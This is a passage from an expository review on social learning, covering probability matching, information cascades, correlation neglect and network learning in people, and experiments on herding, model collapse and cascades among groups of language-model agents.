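Sampling reduces accuracy, but Vul and colleagues argue that it can still be the best use of limited time. Someone who can't calculate a posterior directly may be able to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability. They imagine a few, then choose the option that was best most often. More samples make each choice better but leave time for fewer choices.

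The table below shows a case in which acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes one. There are two options. A right choice earns a point and a wrong one carries no penalty. The chance that a given option is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Samples per choice | Average accuracy | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 67% | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 |
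| 5 | 71% | 171 |

A maximiser who knew the exact probability would be right 75% of the time, so a single sample gives two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is often best in other cases too, including some with as many as 32 options. Taking more samples is better when sampling is very quick or mistakes have worse consequences.

The argument works best for hard problems that come in quick succession. It applies less well to people waiting for their turn in a cascade experiment, who can't use the time they save to make more guesses. It also doesn't explain why people match probabilities in the lever task, because once you know that a lever pays off 70% of the time, always choosing it is quicker than imagining outcomes.

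### Stakes and practice

Vul and colleagues report that David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy found in 2002 that people come closer to maximising when they have more training and larger rewards. If people always made one draw, the size of the reward wouldn't affect their choices.

Vul and colleagues looked for the same effect in 25 earlier experiments on probability matching. For each, they calculated how much more a maximiser would earn than a matcher. If a right answer pays a dollar more than a wrong one and the better option is right 70% of the time, a maximiser earns 12 cents more per choice on average. They then estimated how many samples people were taking. The more people stood to gain from maximising, the more samples they seemed to take, with a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The experiments differed in many other ways, so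 the stakes may not be the only cause.

People come closer to maximising as the stakes rise, which is a serious objection to modelling matching as a fixed habit, as in the chains of sampling learners. Vul and colleagues see this correlation as support for their theory, because people should think harder when more is at stake. But softmax choice also predicts the correlation, so we can't use it to decide which account is right.

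### Distinguishing sampling from softmax error

The two accounts can be hard to tell apart because people may take more than one sample. Suppose someone keeps drawing until one option leads by $T$ draws. If the probability of an option is $p$, they choose it with probability

$$\frac{p^T}{p^T+(1-p)^T}$$

This is the power rule again, with the required lead as the exponent. For a person whose belief is 0.7, raising the required lead from one to two changes choices exactly as much as doubling the stakes does for a softmax chooser who started at 70%.

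Suppose people who think the crowd's choice has a 2/3 chance of being right go against it 25% of the time, roughly as Anderson and Holt's players did. Raising the probabilities to a power of about 1.6 produces this rate, and so does softmax with a $\lambda$ of about 3.3. The two models' predictions diverge as people become more certain.

| Belief in the crowd's choice | Goes against it under the power rule | Goes against it under softmax |
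|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 25% | 25% |
| 8/9 | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.07% | 3.8% |

Anderson and Holt's players with supporting signals had a theoretical belief of 8/9 and went against the cascade nearly 5% of the time, which lies between the two predictions. Choices at a belief of 0.99 would be much more informative. To make sure that people held these beliefs, an experimenter could show them the signals themselves, as March and Ziegelmeyer did, and also ask for their beliefs. An experimenter could also vary the reward while leaving no time for extra samples. Softmax players should still respond to the reward, but samplers shouldn't.

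Koessler and colleagues' data show how useful it is to ask players for their beliefs. Players' choices were strongly consistent with the beliefs they stated, even when those beliefs differed from the theory, which suggests that many apparent errors of choice were really errors of belief. But players in the main line stated their beliefs just before guessing, and some may have adjusted a stated belief to fit a choice they had already made. Asking several related questions would help, because someone who acts on a single sampled hypothesis should make mistakes that are consistent with one another, unlike someone who makes independent softmax errors.

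## Do people allow for shared sources in what others say?

If ten residents recommend the Italian restaurant, they may have had ten separate tips, or they may all have heard the same one. If each tip is right 70% of the time, ten separate tips make the odds in the restaurant's favour about 4,800 to 1, while one shared tip makes them 7 to 3. A Bayesian with a correct model would therefore ask how the ten came to their opinions. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a naive consumer who instead assumes that everyone buying a popular new product has independent evidence that it is good.

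### Counting the first tip sixteen times

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study people who know that everyone ahead of them had a private signal but forget that those people also learned from each other. This is their only mistake, and Eyster and Rabin think of it as a lapse of attention rather than a belief that everyone else ignores the crowd.

Suppose diners speak in turn, and each hears all the earlier speakers before stating an exact probability that the Italian restaurant is better. Tips can have any strength, so a naive listener can attribute any stated belief to a single tip. Here, all six tips happen to be equally strong, and each multiplies the odds of the restaurant it favours by 7/3.

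| Diner | Tip favours | Belief in the Italian if all are Bayesian | Belief in the Italian if all are naive | Times a naive diner counts Ann's tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Italian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bob | Italian | 0.845 | 0.845 | 1 |
| Carly | French | 0.70 | 0.845 | 2 |
| Dan | French | 0.50 | 0.967 | 4 |
| Eve | French | 0.30 | 0.999 | 8 |
| Frank | French | 0.16 | 0.999999 | 16 |

Bob makes no mistake, because Ann had nobody to learn from. Carly adds up the evidence in Ann's belief, Bob's belief and her own tip. Bob's belief already includes Ann's tip, so Carly counts that tip twice. Dan counts it once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carly. If $s_k$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of diner $k$'s signal, the log-odds of diner $t$ are

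$$\ell_t=s_t+\sum_{k<t}2^{\,t-1-k}\,s_k$$

whereas a Bayesian would give every signal a weight of 1. From Carly onwards every new tip favours the French restaurant, yet Dan, Eve and Frank are each surer of the Italian than the person before.

The naive diners would reason correctly if each heard only the person just before them, because they would have nothing to count twice. They also don't double-count evidence that they know everyone has seen, such as a newspaper review.

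In the simplest herding model, where people see only choices between two options, naive people make the same choices as Bayesians and differ only in confidence. Most cascade experiments use this setup, so they are poorly suited to detecting whether people fail to allow for shared sources.

### How often a Bayesian can be confidently wrong

Bayesians with a correct model are rarely both confident and wrong. Of all the occasions on which they are at least 99% sure of something, they can be wrong on at most 1%. Eyster and Rabin turn this into a limit that holds however people learn from each other. With an even prior, the chance that someone gives a false claim a probability of at least $q$ is at most

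$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

This is about 5% for $q=0.95$ and 1% for $q=0.99$. Bayesian herds can often be wrong, but only if the people in them are fairly unsure.

Naive people exceeded the limit in a simulation by Eyster and Rabin. People in a line stated their exact beliefs, and their signals could be arbitrarily strong. Bayesians are guaranteed to learn the truth under these conditions. The tenth naive person gave the truth a probability of 5% or less in 11% of runs, compared with 0.2% for the tenth Bayesian.

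A naive group's belief tends to move further in whichever direction it already leans, because later people count the same evidence again, whereas a Bayesian's belief has no tendency to rise or fall. If the diners' confidence that the Italian restaurant is better stays between 90% and 99% for long enough, it is probably the worse restaurant. Repeated counting would soon have pushed their confidence past 99%, so a steady run of tips against the restaurant must have kept their confidence down.

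Naive people can even do worse than if they had heard nobody. In the simulated case, they end up certain of the wrong answer about one time in nine. If the penalty for a stated belief is the fourth power of its distance from the truth, their average penalty is about 1/9, while someone who ignored all evidence and always said one half would have a penalty of only 1/16. With the usual squared penalty, naive people still do better by listening, because always saying one half would bring a penalty of 1/4.

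### Small errors about other people

Naive imitation is a large mistake about how others think, but *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that a tiny mistake about what others like can be just as harmful. In the paper's model, the state can be any number in a range, such as the quality of a product. Everyone gets one private signal about it, then repeatedly meets random people and sees which of two actions each one takes, such as recommending the product or not. These actions depend on tastes as well as beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes are distributed, everyone learns the true quality. But for any given quality, an arbitrarily small error about the distribution of tastes can make everyone certain of that quality, whatever the truth.

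One of their examples is a product with fake recommenders. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and when genuine customers believe the quality is $q$, a share $0.2+0.6q$ of them recommend the product. One person in a hundred is paid to recommend it, and nobody suspects this. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone sees the overall share of recommendations in each round.

Suppose people start with the correct belief that quality is 0.5. They expect 50% to recommend the product but see 50.5%, so they raise their estimate to 0.508. More genuine customers now recommend it, which brings the share to 51.0% and the estimate to 0.517. After about 90 rounds, everyone is convinced that quality is 1. If only one person in a thousand were paid, this would take about ten times as long, but the outcome would be the same. Nothing corrects the drift because, after the first private signals, the real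 quality affects recommendations only through what people already believe.

This result depends on the state being finely graded. If quality could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, a share of 50.5% would still fit 0.5 best, and nobody would change their mind. Frick and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of possible states, errors below a certain size are harmless, though this size shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. Fresh private signals in every round would also pull beliefs towards the truth, but if the signals are weak, people might still end up far from it. A few people who know the true distribution of tastes can keep everyone else close to the truth, but only if they also know exactly how many others are mistaken.

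Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, find, however, that small errors don't stop people from learning in a model with two states if each state makes some action more likely than the other state does, whatever people currently believe. This condition would hold if a few residents always followed their own tips. A town choosing between two restaurants is therefore less vulnerable to small errors than one rating a restaurant on a fine scale.

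People consider the tastes of those they learn from. In three experiments reported in *A rational framework for group-based selective social learning* (2025), participants used group identity as a clue to others' preferences when choosing whom to learn from, and a range of simpler rules could not explain their choices. These results are evidence against the crudest kinds of imitation, but people who consider others' tastes can still misjudge them slightly.

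### Reports built on the same number

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people count shared evidence more than once. Participants estimated a hidden number from several noisy ones. In one task, some participants saw four independent draws (810, −822, −99 and 409). Their average, 74.5, is a good estimate. Others saw 810 and three reports (−6, 355.5 and 609.5), each the average of 810 and one of the other draws.

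Both groups had the same information, because you can double a report and subtract 810 to recover the draw behind it. But if you average the four numbers you see, you get 442.25, because 810 has a weight of 5/8. The median answer was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the shared number, to 1, for someone who takes every report at face value. In the main version of the experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. People did not improve over ten tasks. Individuals differed widely. In a model they fitted with two types of people, about 17% corrected almost fully and the other 83% had a typical score of 0.79.

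Tripling the rewards hardly changed the median score, which was 0.65. In the experiments on probability matching, by contrast, people came closer to maximising when they had more to gain. Higher rewards should have helped if people neglected the overlap to save effort, so it seems more likely that they never noticed the problem. Enke and Zimmermann found that most participants could do the necessary arithmetic, and that drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals strongly affected their beliefs. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was zero, although individual scores still varied widely.

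Another set of experiments gives a more favourable picture of people's reasoning. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, asked people to judge which of two urns was in use after hearing from informants who had seen balls drawn from it. Suppose each ball indicates the right urn 70% of the time, and three informants name the same urn. A Bayesian would give that urn a probability of 0.93 if they had each seen a different ball, but only 0.70 if they had all seen the same one. Whalen and colleagues compared people's judgements with Bayesian predictions of this kind and concluded that people are sensitive to whether informants share their evidence. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, study the same question in children, who may have to weigh a majority's opinion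 against their own experience.

The two findings can be reconciled, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Participants in the urn task only need to notice that the informants saw the same ball, while those in Enke and Zimmermann's main task must also work out what information each average is based on. Their simpler version suggests that people can allow for a shared source when it is easy to see. People can also be sensitive to shared evidence without discounting it correctly, for example if they discount it by only a fifth of the right amount.

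### Villagers and students in networks

Shared sources are much harder to spot when people talk in a network, because their own opinions come back to them through others. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran the same experiment with 665 people from villages in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a leading university in Mexico City. Seven people at a time sat apart, each with a map of a network showing whose guesses they could see. Each person got one signal about which of two bags was in use, and the signal was right five times in seven. They then guessed the bag in each round, for six rounds on average, and kept a record of all the guesses they had seen.

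Chandrasekhar and colleagues compare Bayesians, who know that some others may not be Bayesian, with people who adopt the most common of the latest guesses they can see, including their own. The second rule is a version of DeGroot's averaging for yes-or-no opinions. Under this rule, a *clan*, a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it, can get stuck on a wrong opinion.

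Suppose three friends all watch each other, and each also watches one outsider. If tips are right 70% of the time, there is a 2.7% chance that all three friends start with wrong ones. Each then sees three guesses for the wrong restaurant, including their own, and at most one against it. They never change their minds, whatever the rest of the town learns. In a town with a thousand such groups, about 27 would be stuck from the first round. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also simulated majority-following on the social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20–25% of the network got stuck on the wrong answer.

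The experiment used networks in which Bayesians and majority-followers should sometimes act differently. The table shows how often participants acted as a majority-follower would, or failed to act as a Bayesian would.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with their clan's wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failed to copy a neighbour who could see everything they could and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
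| Reacted to neighbours' new guesses after they could have worked out what most of the first signals showed | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacted to a new guess by a neighbour who could see nothing they couldn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The best-fitting share of Bayesians was 10% among the villagers and 50% among the students. The standard errors were 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could be zero. The students had much more formal education, but the two samples also differed in other ways, so education may not explain the whole gap.

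Some of the majority-followers may have reasoned better than the estimates suggest. In the second round, both models predict that people will follow the majority of the guesses they can see, but about 13% of guesses did not follow it. The Bayesians in the model ignore such slips, because Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to allow for them with seven players would take 377 million years. A participant who did allow for slips might have good reason to keep watching a less informed neighbour, since a repeated guess suggests that the first was not a mistake. But slips were equally common in both samples, so they can't easily explain the gap between villagers and students.

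Smaller networks have given mixed results. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that Choi and others found behaviour consistent with Bayesian reasoning in networks of three people. Corazzini and others had people in networks of four exchange exact numbers to estimate the average of their signals, and the final estimates showed double counting.

### Advice and actions

People may treat an opinion differently when someone offers it as advice. Boğaçhan Çelen, Shachar Kariv and Andrew Schotter tested this in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (2010). Participants made decisions in turn and could learn from the previous person's action, that person's advice, or both. In equilibrium, advice and actions carried the same information, but participants were more willing to follow advice than to copy an action, and they earned more when they could get advice.

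This fits the finding from cascade games that people copy others less than they should. If people learn too little from others' actions, advice can help by making the same information more persuasive. That would be less helpful if several advisers had the same source, because people would give extra weight to evidence they might also count more than once. The experiment doesn't test this, since each participant had only one adviser.

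### Too little imitation and too much trust

In the combined data from 13 cascade experiments, people copied others too rarely, even after the correction to the payoffs. But Enke and Zimmermann's participants gave repeated information too much weight. Eyster and Rabin argue that the same person can make both mistakes, learning too little from each action and failing to discount actions that repeat old evidence.

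March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment on excessive herding shows how this could work. The people guessing in public had signals that were right 67% of the time. An observer's own signal was worth about 0.4 of one of these signals if it was right 57% of the time, and about 2.6 if it was right 86% of the time. Observers might, for example, count every guess they see as half a public guesser's signal.

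- After a single contrary guess, the weak observer compares 0.5 with 0.4 and is nearly undecided, although the first guess deserves the weight of a full signal. The observer copies too little.
- After six contrary guesses in a row, the strong observer compares 3 with 2.6 and joins the crowd, although even long runs of guesses contained no more information than two signals. The observer copies too much.

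The real participants erred in the same two directions. Repetition can't be the only cause, because people with strong signals also followed the crowd too much when they could see the others' actual signals, which were all independent. Some evidence still suggests that naive imitation plays a part. Eyster and Rabin cite a 2004 analysis of cascade experiments by Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, in which more participants resembled naive imitators than any other type.

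A group can still count the same evidence repeatedly even if its members learn too little from each person. In Eyster and Rabin's model, people who discount others' actions so heavily that they can never be more than 90% sure of the truth will still sometimes become 90% sure of something false. In the long run, the weight people give to early evidence relative to later evidence matters most, but most cascade experiments have measured the weight they give to their own signals relative to other people's.

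## Do groups of language models behave as the theory predicts?

A language model generates its output by repeatedly drawing the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from probabilities it learned from text, so it resembles a sampling agent. Language models also receive text generated by other models, in training and when several work on one task, so groups of them can learn from each other. They are convenient to study because a researcher can wipe a model's memory, change one number in the instructions and ask the same question 200 times.

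But drawing words at random differs from drawing hypotheses from a posterior. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the words are. At temperature $\tau$, the model raises each token's learned probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. This is the power rule from the study of language, applied to words rather than hypotheses. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting answers follow anything like a posterior.

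### Does a single model sample from its beliefs?

A chain of samplers converges to their shared prior, so asking one model a chain of questions might reveal its prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-4. In one task they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of twelve questions for each task, at temperature 1.

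The peaks of the final distributions matched those from chains of people for lifespans, cake baking times and four other everyday quantities. Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human data exist only as published charts. They also tested the method on separate judgements about causes. For causes that prevent an effect, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a flat prior. For causes that produce an effect, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.85, so the recovered prior hardly helped.

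In the coin task, the researchers told GPT-4 how many of ten tosses had landed heads and asked it to predict the number in the next 100. They used the prediction to simulate ten new tosses for the next step in the chain. Most chains ended with predictions near 0 or 100, as if GPT-4's prior gave almost all its probability to coins with two heads or two tails.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and just repeats the share of heads it was given, predicting 30 out of 100 after seeing 3 out of 10. The next ten tosses will contain three heads on average, but perhaps two or five. The share drifts at random until it hits 0 or 1, where it stays. It has no tendency to rise or fall, so a chain that starts at three heads ends at all heads with probability 0.3. The drift is fast. The chance that two tosses of the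 current coin differ shrinks by a tenth each round on average, to 28% of its initial value after twelve rounds. A researcher could then mistake the final distribution for the model's prior, when the procedure alone produced it.

The same doubt applies to the forecasts Zhu and Griffiths collected from GPT-4. They gave it a date for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new date for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. The median answer settled at 2042. A model that always added between nine and ten years to the date it was given would produce the same median without drawing its answers from a belief.

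Cui and Yu propose a test that starts the chains from different values. Chains of samplers should end up at the same distribution from any start, but chains of models that copy the share of heads should not. Cui and Yu tried the test on six models, all now several generations old.

| Model | Final estimates in the coin task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, in proportions that depended on the start |
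| GPT-4o | Nearly all heads, whatever the start |
| Gemma 2 2B | Similar to GPT-4o, but avoiding all heads instead of all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around one half, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low, whatever the start |

GPT-4o mini's results fit the copying rule closely. GPT-4o almost never predicted zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. In the lifespan task, the starting point eventually stopped affecting every model's chains, which Cui and Yu take as evidence that the models sample.

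That conclusion is too strong, because chains of maximisers can also lose the influence of their starting point, as the two-language chain does when speakers sometimes make errors. So would a chain using a model that always gave the same lifespan for the same age, because the researchers draw each new age at random. The test can therefore show that some models don't sample, but it can't confirm that a model does. It also needs long chains, because even a true sampler can lose that influence slowly. With a prior that strongly favoured two-headed or two-tailed coins and had only the weight of a tenth of a toss, the chain would keep 89% of its initial lean after twelve rounds.

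These experiments show that the same model can look like a sampler in one task and a copier in another. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their method assumes the model samples from its posterior, and researchers should check this assumption for each task before inferring a prior from a chain.

### Chains in which each model trains the next

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained each generation of models on text from the previous one. This training changes a model's learned weights, while questions in a prompt do not. Researchers already knew that repeated training on model output makes the output less varied, a problem called *model collapse*. Guo and colleagues asked whether iterated learning predicts which parts of a language disappear first.

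The researchers used two models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages. Every learner therefore started with the same biases, as in Griffiths and Kalish's chains. The researchers repeated each condition five times.

Rare forms disappeared first. In LLaMA-2's chains, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The share of regular forms in a set of test verbs rose from 62% to 87% in English, and also rose in German and Turkish.

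Guo and colleagues' more distinctive prediction was about compositionality, which they measured by how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. They expected the score to rise at first, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then to fall, because nothing in the chain rewarded being understood. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the chain started from artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, so the early rise was not just due to the removal of messy data.

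They then kept only 70% of each generation's passages. When they chose these at random, the final score was 0.33, about the same as without a filter. When a larger model chose the passages that best conveyed their content, the score stayed at 0.48. The random filter is a good control because it shows that the benefit came from which passages the larger model chose, not from having less text.

This result supports the broad idea from the study of language that repeated learning exaggerates learners' biases unless something else counteracts them. It is much weaker evidence that the models behave like Bayesian samplers. The original model had learned from human text, in which the share of regular verb forms is about 0.61. If its prior resembled the language it ordinarily writes, a chain of samplers should have stayed near 0.61, but the share reached 0.87 and was still rising.

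The way the models produced text may explain part of this. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and kept only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. Suppose a model has two ways to continue a sentence and gives the rarer one a probability of 10%. The temperature lowers this to 6%. If the next model learned the 6% exactly, the temperature would lower it to 3%, and the 95% cut-off would then remove it. The rise and fall in compositionality also occurred at a temperature of 1, so the temperature does not fully explain it. Guo and colleagues describe the link with iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

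### A herding theorem for agents with Bayes' rule built in

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that agents built on language models will herd. In each agent, a language model reads a text and answers a few questions about it, such as whether a post contains hate speech. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule to those answers and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

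The agents act in turn, and the theorem covers two arrangements:

- Each agent keeps its text and the model's answers private, but everyone later sees its action.
- Each agent also shares the model's answers with a fixed number of agents after it. These agents use the answers and ignore the corresponding actions.

In both cases, an information cascade starts after finitely many agents with probability 1. Each agent's private evidence has limited strength, as in the restaurant example. Sharing a fixed number of answers raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

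In Jain and Krishnamurthy's example, agents used the model Mixtral-8x7B to decide whether a user spreads hate speech, and the model's reading of each post was right 80% of the time. They show two runs with different priors. Both ended in a cascade, one on the wrong answer. With an even prior and the rules of the restaurant example, readings this accurate would produce a wrong cascade one time in seven. A more accurate model makes a wrong cascade less likely, because the public belief has to be stronger before an agent ignores its own reading. They also propose letting agents reveal their readings until the public belief passes a threshold, much as Banerjee suggested letting the first few people choose without seeing each other's choices.

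These agents are Bayesian because the researchers designed them that way. The theorem is useful to engineers building such a system, but it doesn't predict what language models do when they read each other's conclusions directly.

Jain and Krishnamurthy have a test for models without the added program, which checks whether some set of utilities, together with a cost of paying attention, would make a model's choices optimal. They applied it to an agent that sorted texts into six levels of hate speech, and found utilities that fit. The test is lenient because the researcher picks the utilities after seeing the choices. The results are consistent with their conclusion that language-model agents act as Bayesians with limited attention, but don't establish it.

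### Traders who trust their own information

A better test gives a language model a private signal, shows it what others did and lets it decide. Hansen and Lee (2025) did this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff study that reran classic laboratory experiments on investor herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than human participants had.

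Hansen and Lee call these decisions more rational than people's. However, the models could be made to herd when herding was optimal if the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit. A payoff-maximising Bayesian would do so without being told. Without that instruction, the models behaved more like the participants in cascade experiments who gave their own signals too much weight.

Other financial tests seem to point the opposite way. *Fin-Bias* (2026) measured how often models' stock recommendations agreed with those of professional analysts. When the prompt included the analysts' ratings, agreement rose in nearly every category, and many models averaged above 90%. But proprietary models such as GPT-5 agreed with the analysts roughly 85 to 90% of the time without seeing the ratings. An analyst's rating is also evidence, so agreeing with it more often need not be a mistake. *AI Agent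 Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, contrasts the two studies and notes that nobody has tested which behaviour prevails in live markets.

### Songs that become popular by chance

In the largest study of herding among language models, the agents receive no private signal and there is no right answer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets chose among the same 48 unknown songs. In some markets, they could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

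Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and ran 12,960 agents on each of 13 language models. Each agent had a short description of a person, including their favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw no information about others. Eight populations of 720 agents each saw running counts of recommendations beside titles in random order, and eight more saw the titles ranked by those counts.

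With the counts visible, the recommendations of all 13 models shifted from what each recommended independently. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times as large as the shift among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked. The size of the shift varied a lot between models. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked songs, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people did.

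Early luck also affected which songs became popular. In every model, when songs were ranked, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. In 15 of the 16 human markets, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. For the models, the average change was close to zero when songs were ranked.

Models that scored higher on a general index of ability shifted less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for ranked songs. Newer models may therefore herd less on a task like this, as Hashemi and colleagues expect, but they warn that harder tasks or pressure from other agents could increase herding.

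The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to music, downloaded songs and could sample as many as they liked. People also tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list, and most of the models did not, so the human figures for ranked songs may exaggerate how much people cared about popularity.

It is harder to say whether the agents should have ignored the counts. An agent that has seen only titles might reasonably use the counts to decide which lyrics to read. Krafft and colleagues' social sampling uses popularity in this way, but it works only if popularity gets the right weight. The runaway songs are what you would expect if the agents gave popularity too much weight.

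The agents in each population were also copies of one model reading the same lyrics. Their opinions differed only through the assigned tastes and random draws, so a hundred recommendations carried much less information than a hundred people's would. A Bayesian agent that knew this would heavily discount the counts. These results look more like a failure to allow for shared sources than like a Bayesian cascade, but the experiment had no true state and no known signals, so it can't distinguish between the two.

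### Narrow attention and averaging

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, start from DeGroot's averaging model. They argue that it overstates how much information a group of language models combines, because a model takes in only part of what it could read. In their version, agent $i$ gives source $j$ a score $s_{ij}$, which is higher if $i$ often hears from $j$ and if $j$ is central in the network. The weight it gives to $j$'s opinion is

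$$C_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the width of attention. Suppose a central agent's score is twice that of each of three others. At $\beta=1$, it gets 40% of the reader's attention. At $\beta=0.3$ it gets 77%, and at $\beta=0.1$ more than 99%.

They measure the result by the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted independent opinions that would be as accurate as the group's estimate. It equals $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the final weight on agent $i$'s first opinion. When attention is narrow enough and everyone's highest-scoring source is the same agent, the effective sample size is at most 8, however many agents there are. Wide attention removes this limit, but the group uses everyone's information equally only if listening is mutual and all agents listen to the same number of others. In the town of 1,000 people who all listen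 to one critic, even the widest attention gives an effective sample size of about 9.

The main experiments used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. In one, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the most central agent was confidently wrong. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In another, 16 agents played Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and accuracy rose by 61 points. When the researchers removed the influential wrong agent, accuracy no longer collapsed when attention was narrow. A rule that reduced the weight of any source receiving too much of the group's attention also prevented most of the damage.

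This is good evidence for Golub and Jackson's conclusion that a few overly influential members can ruin a crowd's judgement. It is weaker evidence of how narrow language models' attention is, because Liu and colleagues decided which messages each agent saw. People given only the messages of a confident, mistaken colleague might do no better.

The model has no Bayesian component. In a simpler task where agents exchanged numerical estimates, a weighted average of their first estimates accounted for 74% of the variation in the group's answers. As with DeGroot's rule, only the first round of this averaging could match Bayes' rule.

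### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

Economists usually assume a rule that a group's members follow and derive the group's behaviour from it. With language models, researchers can measure the rule instead. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured it in networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent ran on Mistral 7B and was given only the text of the post, how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared it. If it declined, it was asked again whenever more of those accounts shared the post, with no memory of having declined.

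They first asked a single agent about every relevant combination 200 times, which took about two million queries per post. Call $f(m,k)$ the chance that an agent shares when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have done so. Because each answer is a separate draw, the chance that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(m',k)\bigr)$$

For example, if the chances of sharing at the first three exposures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent will have shared by the third with probability $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.6$, or about 0.57.

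With these measurements, a standard theory of cascades closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Whether agents shared a post depended on how many contacts they had, as well as on the proportion of those contacts who had shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. On networks where a few agents have very many contacts, predictions that used an average response for all agents implied that a tiny number of initial sharers would be enough for a post to reach half the network. In the full simulations, the initial sharers had to make up between about 6% and 15% of all agents, depending on the post.

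A Bayesian could also respond to the number of contacts. Suppose an agent starts out against sharing by $c$ in log-odds, each contact who shares adds $a$, and each who doesn't subtracts $b$. The agent becomes more likely than not to share when the fraction of sharers reaches

$$\frac{m}{k}=\frac{b+c/k}{a+b}$$

which falls as the number of contacts grows. The measured fraction fell in the same way, from about 0.3 with 20 contacts to about 0.1 with 152. But among agents with many contacts, an additional sharer sometimes made sharing less likely, which this Bayesian would never do. The prompt also told agents to maximise engagement, not to judge whether a post was true, so there was no state for them to learn about.

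A *threshold model*, in which people act once enough others have, fit the agents' behavior better than any model in which people weigh evidence. Baumann and Starnini expected a close match because their agents had no memory and saw only the quantities measured. Modeling an agent that remembered earlier conversations or read its contacts' arguments would require a much larger set of measurements. Their results also come from one small language model, one prompt and four posts.
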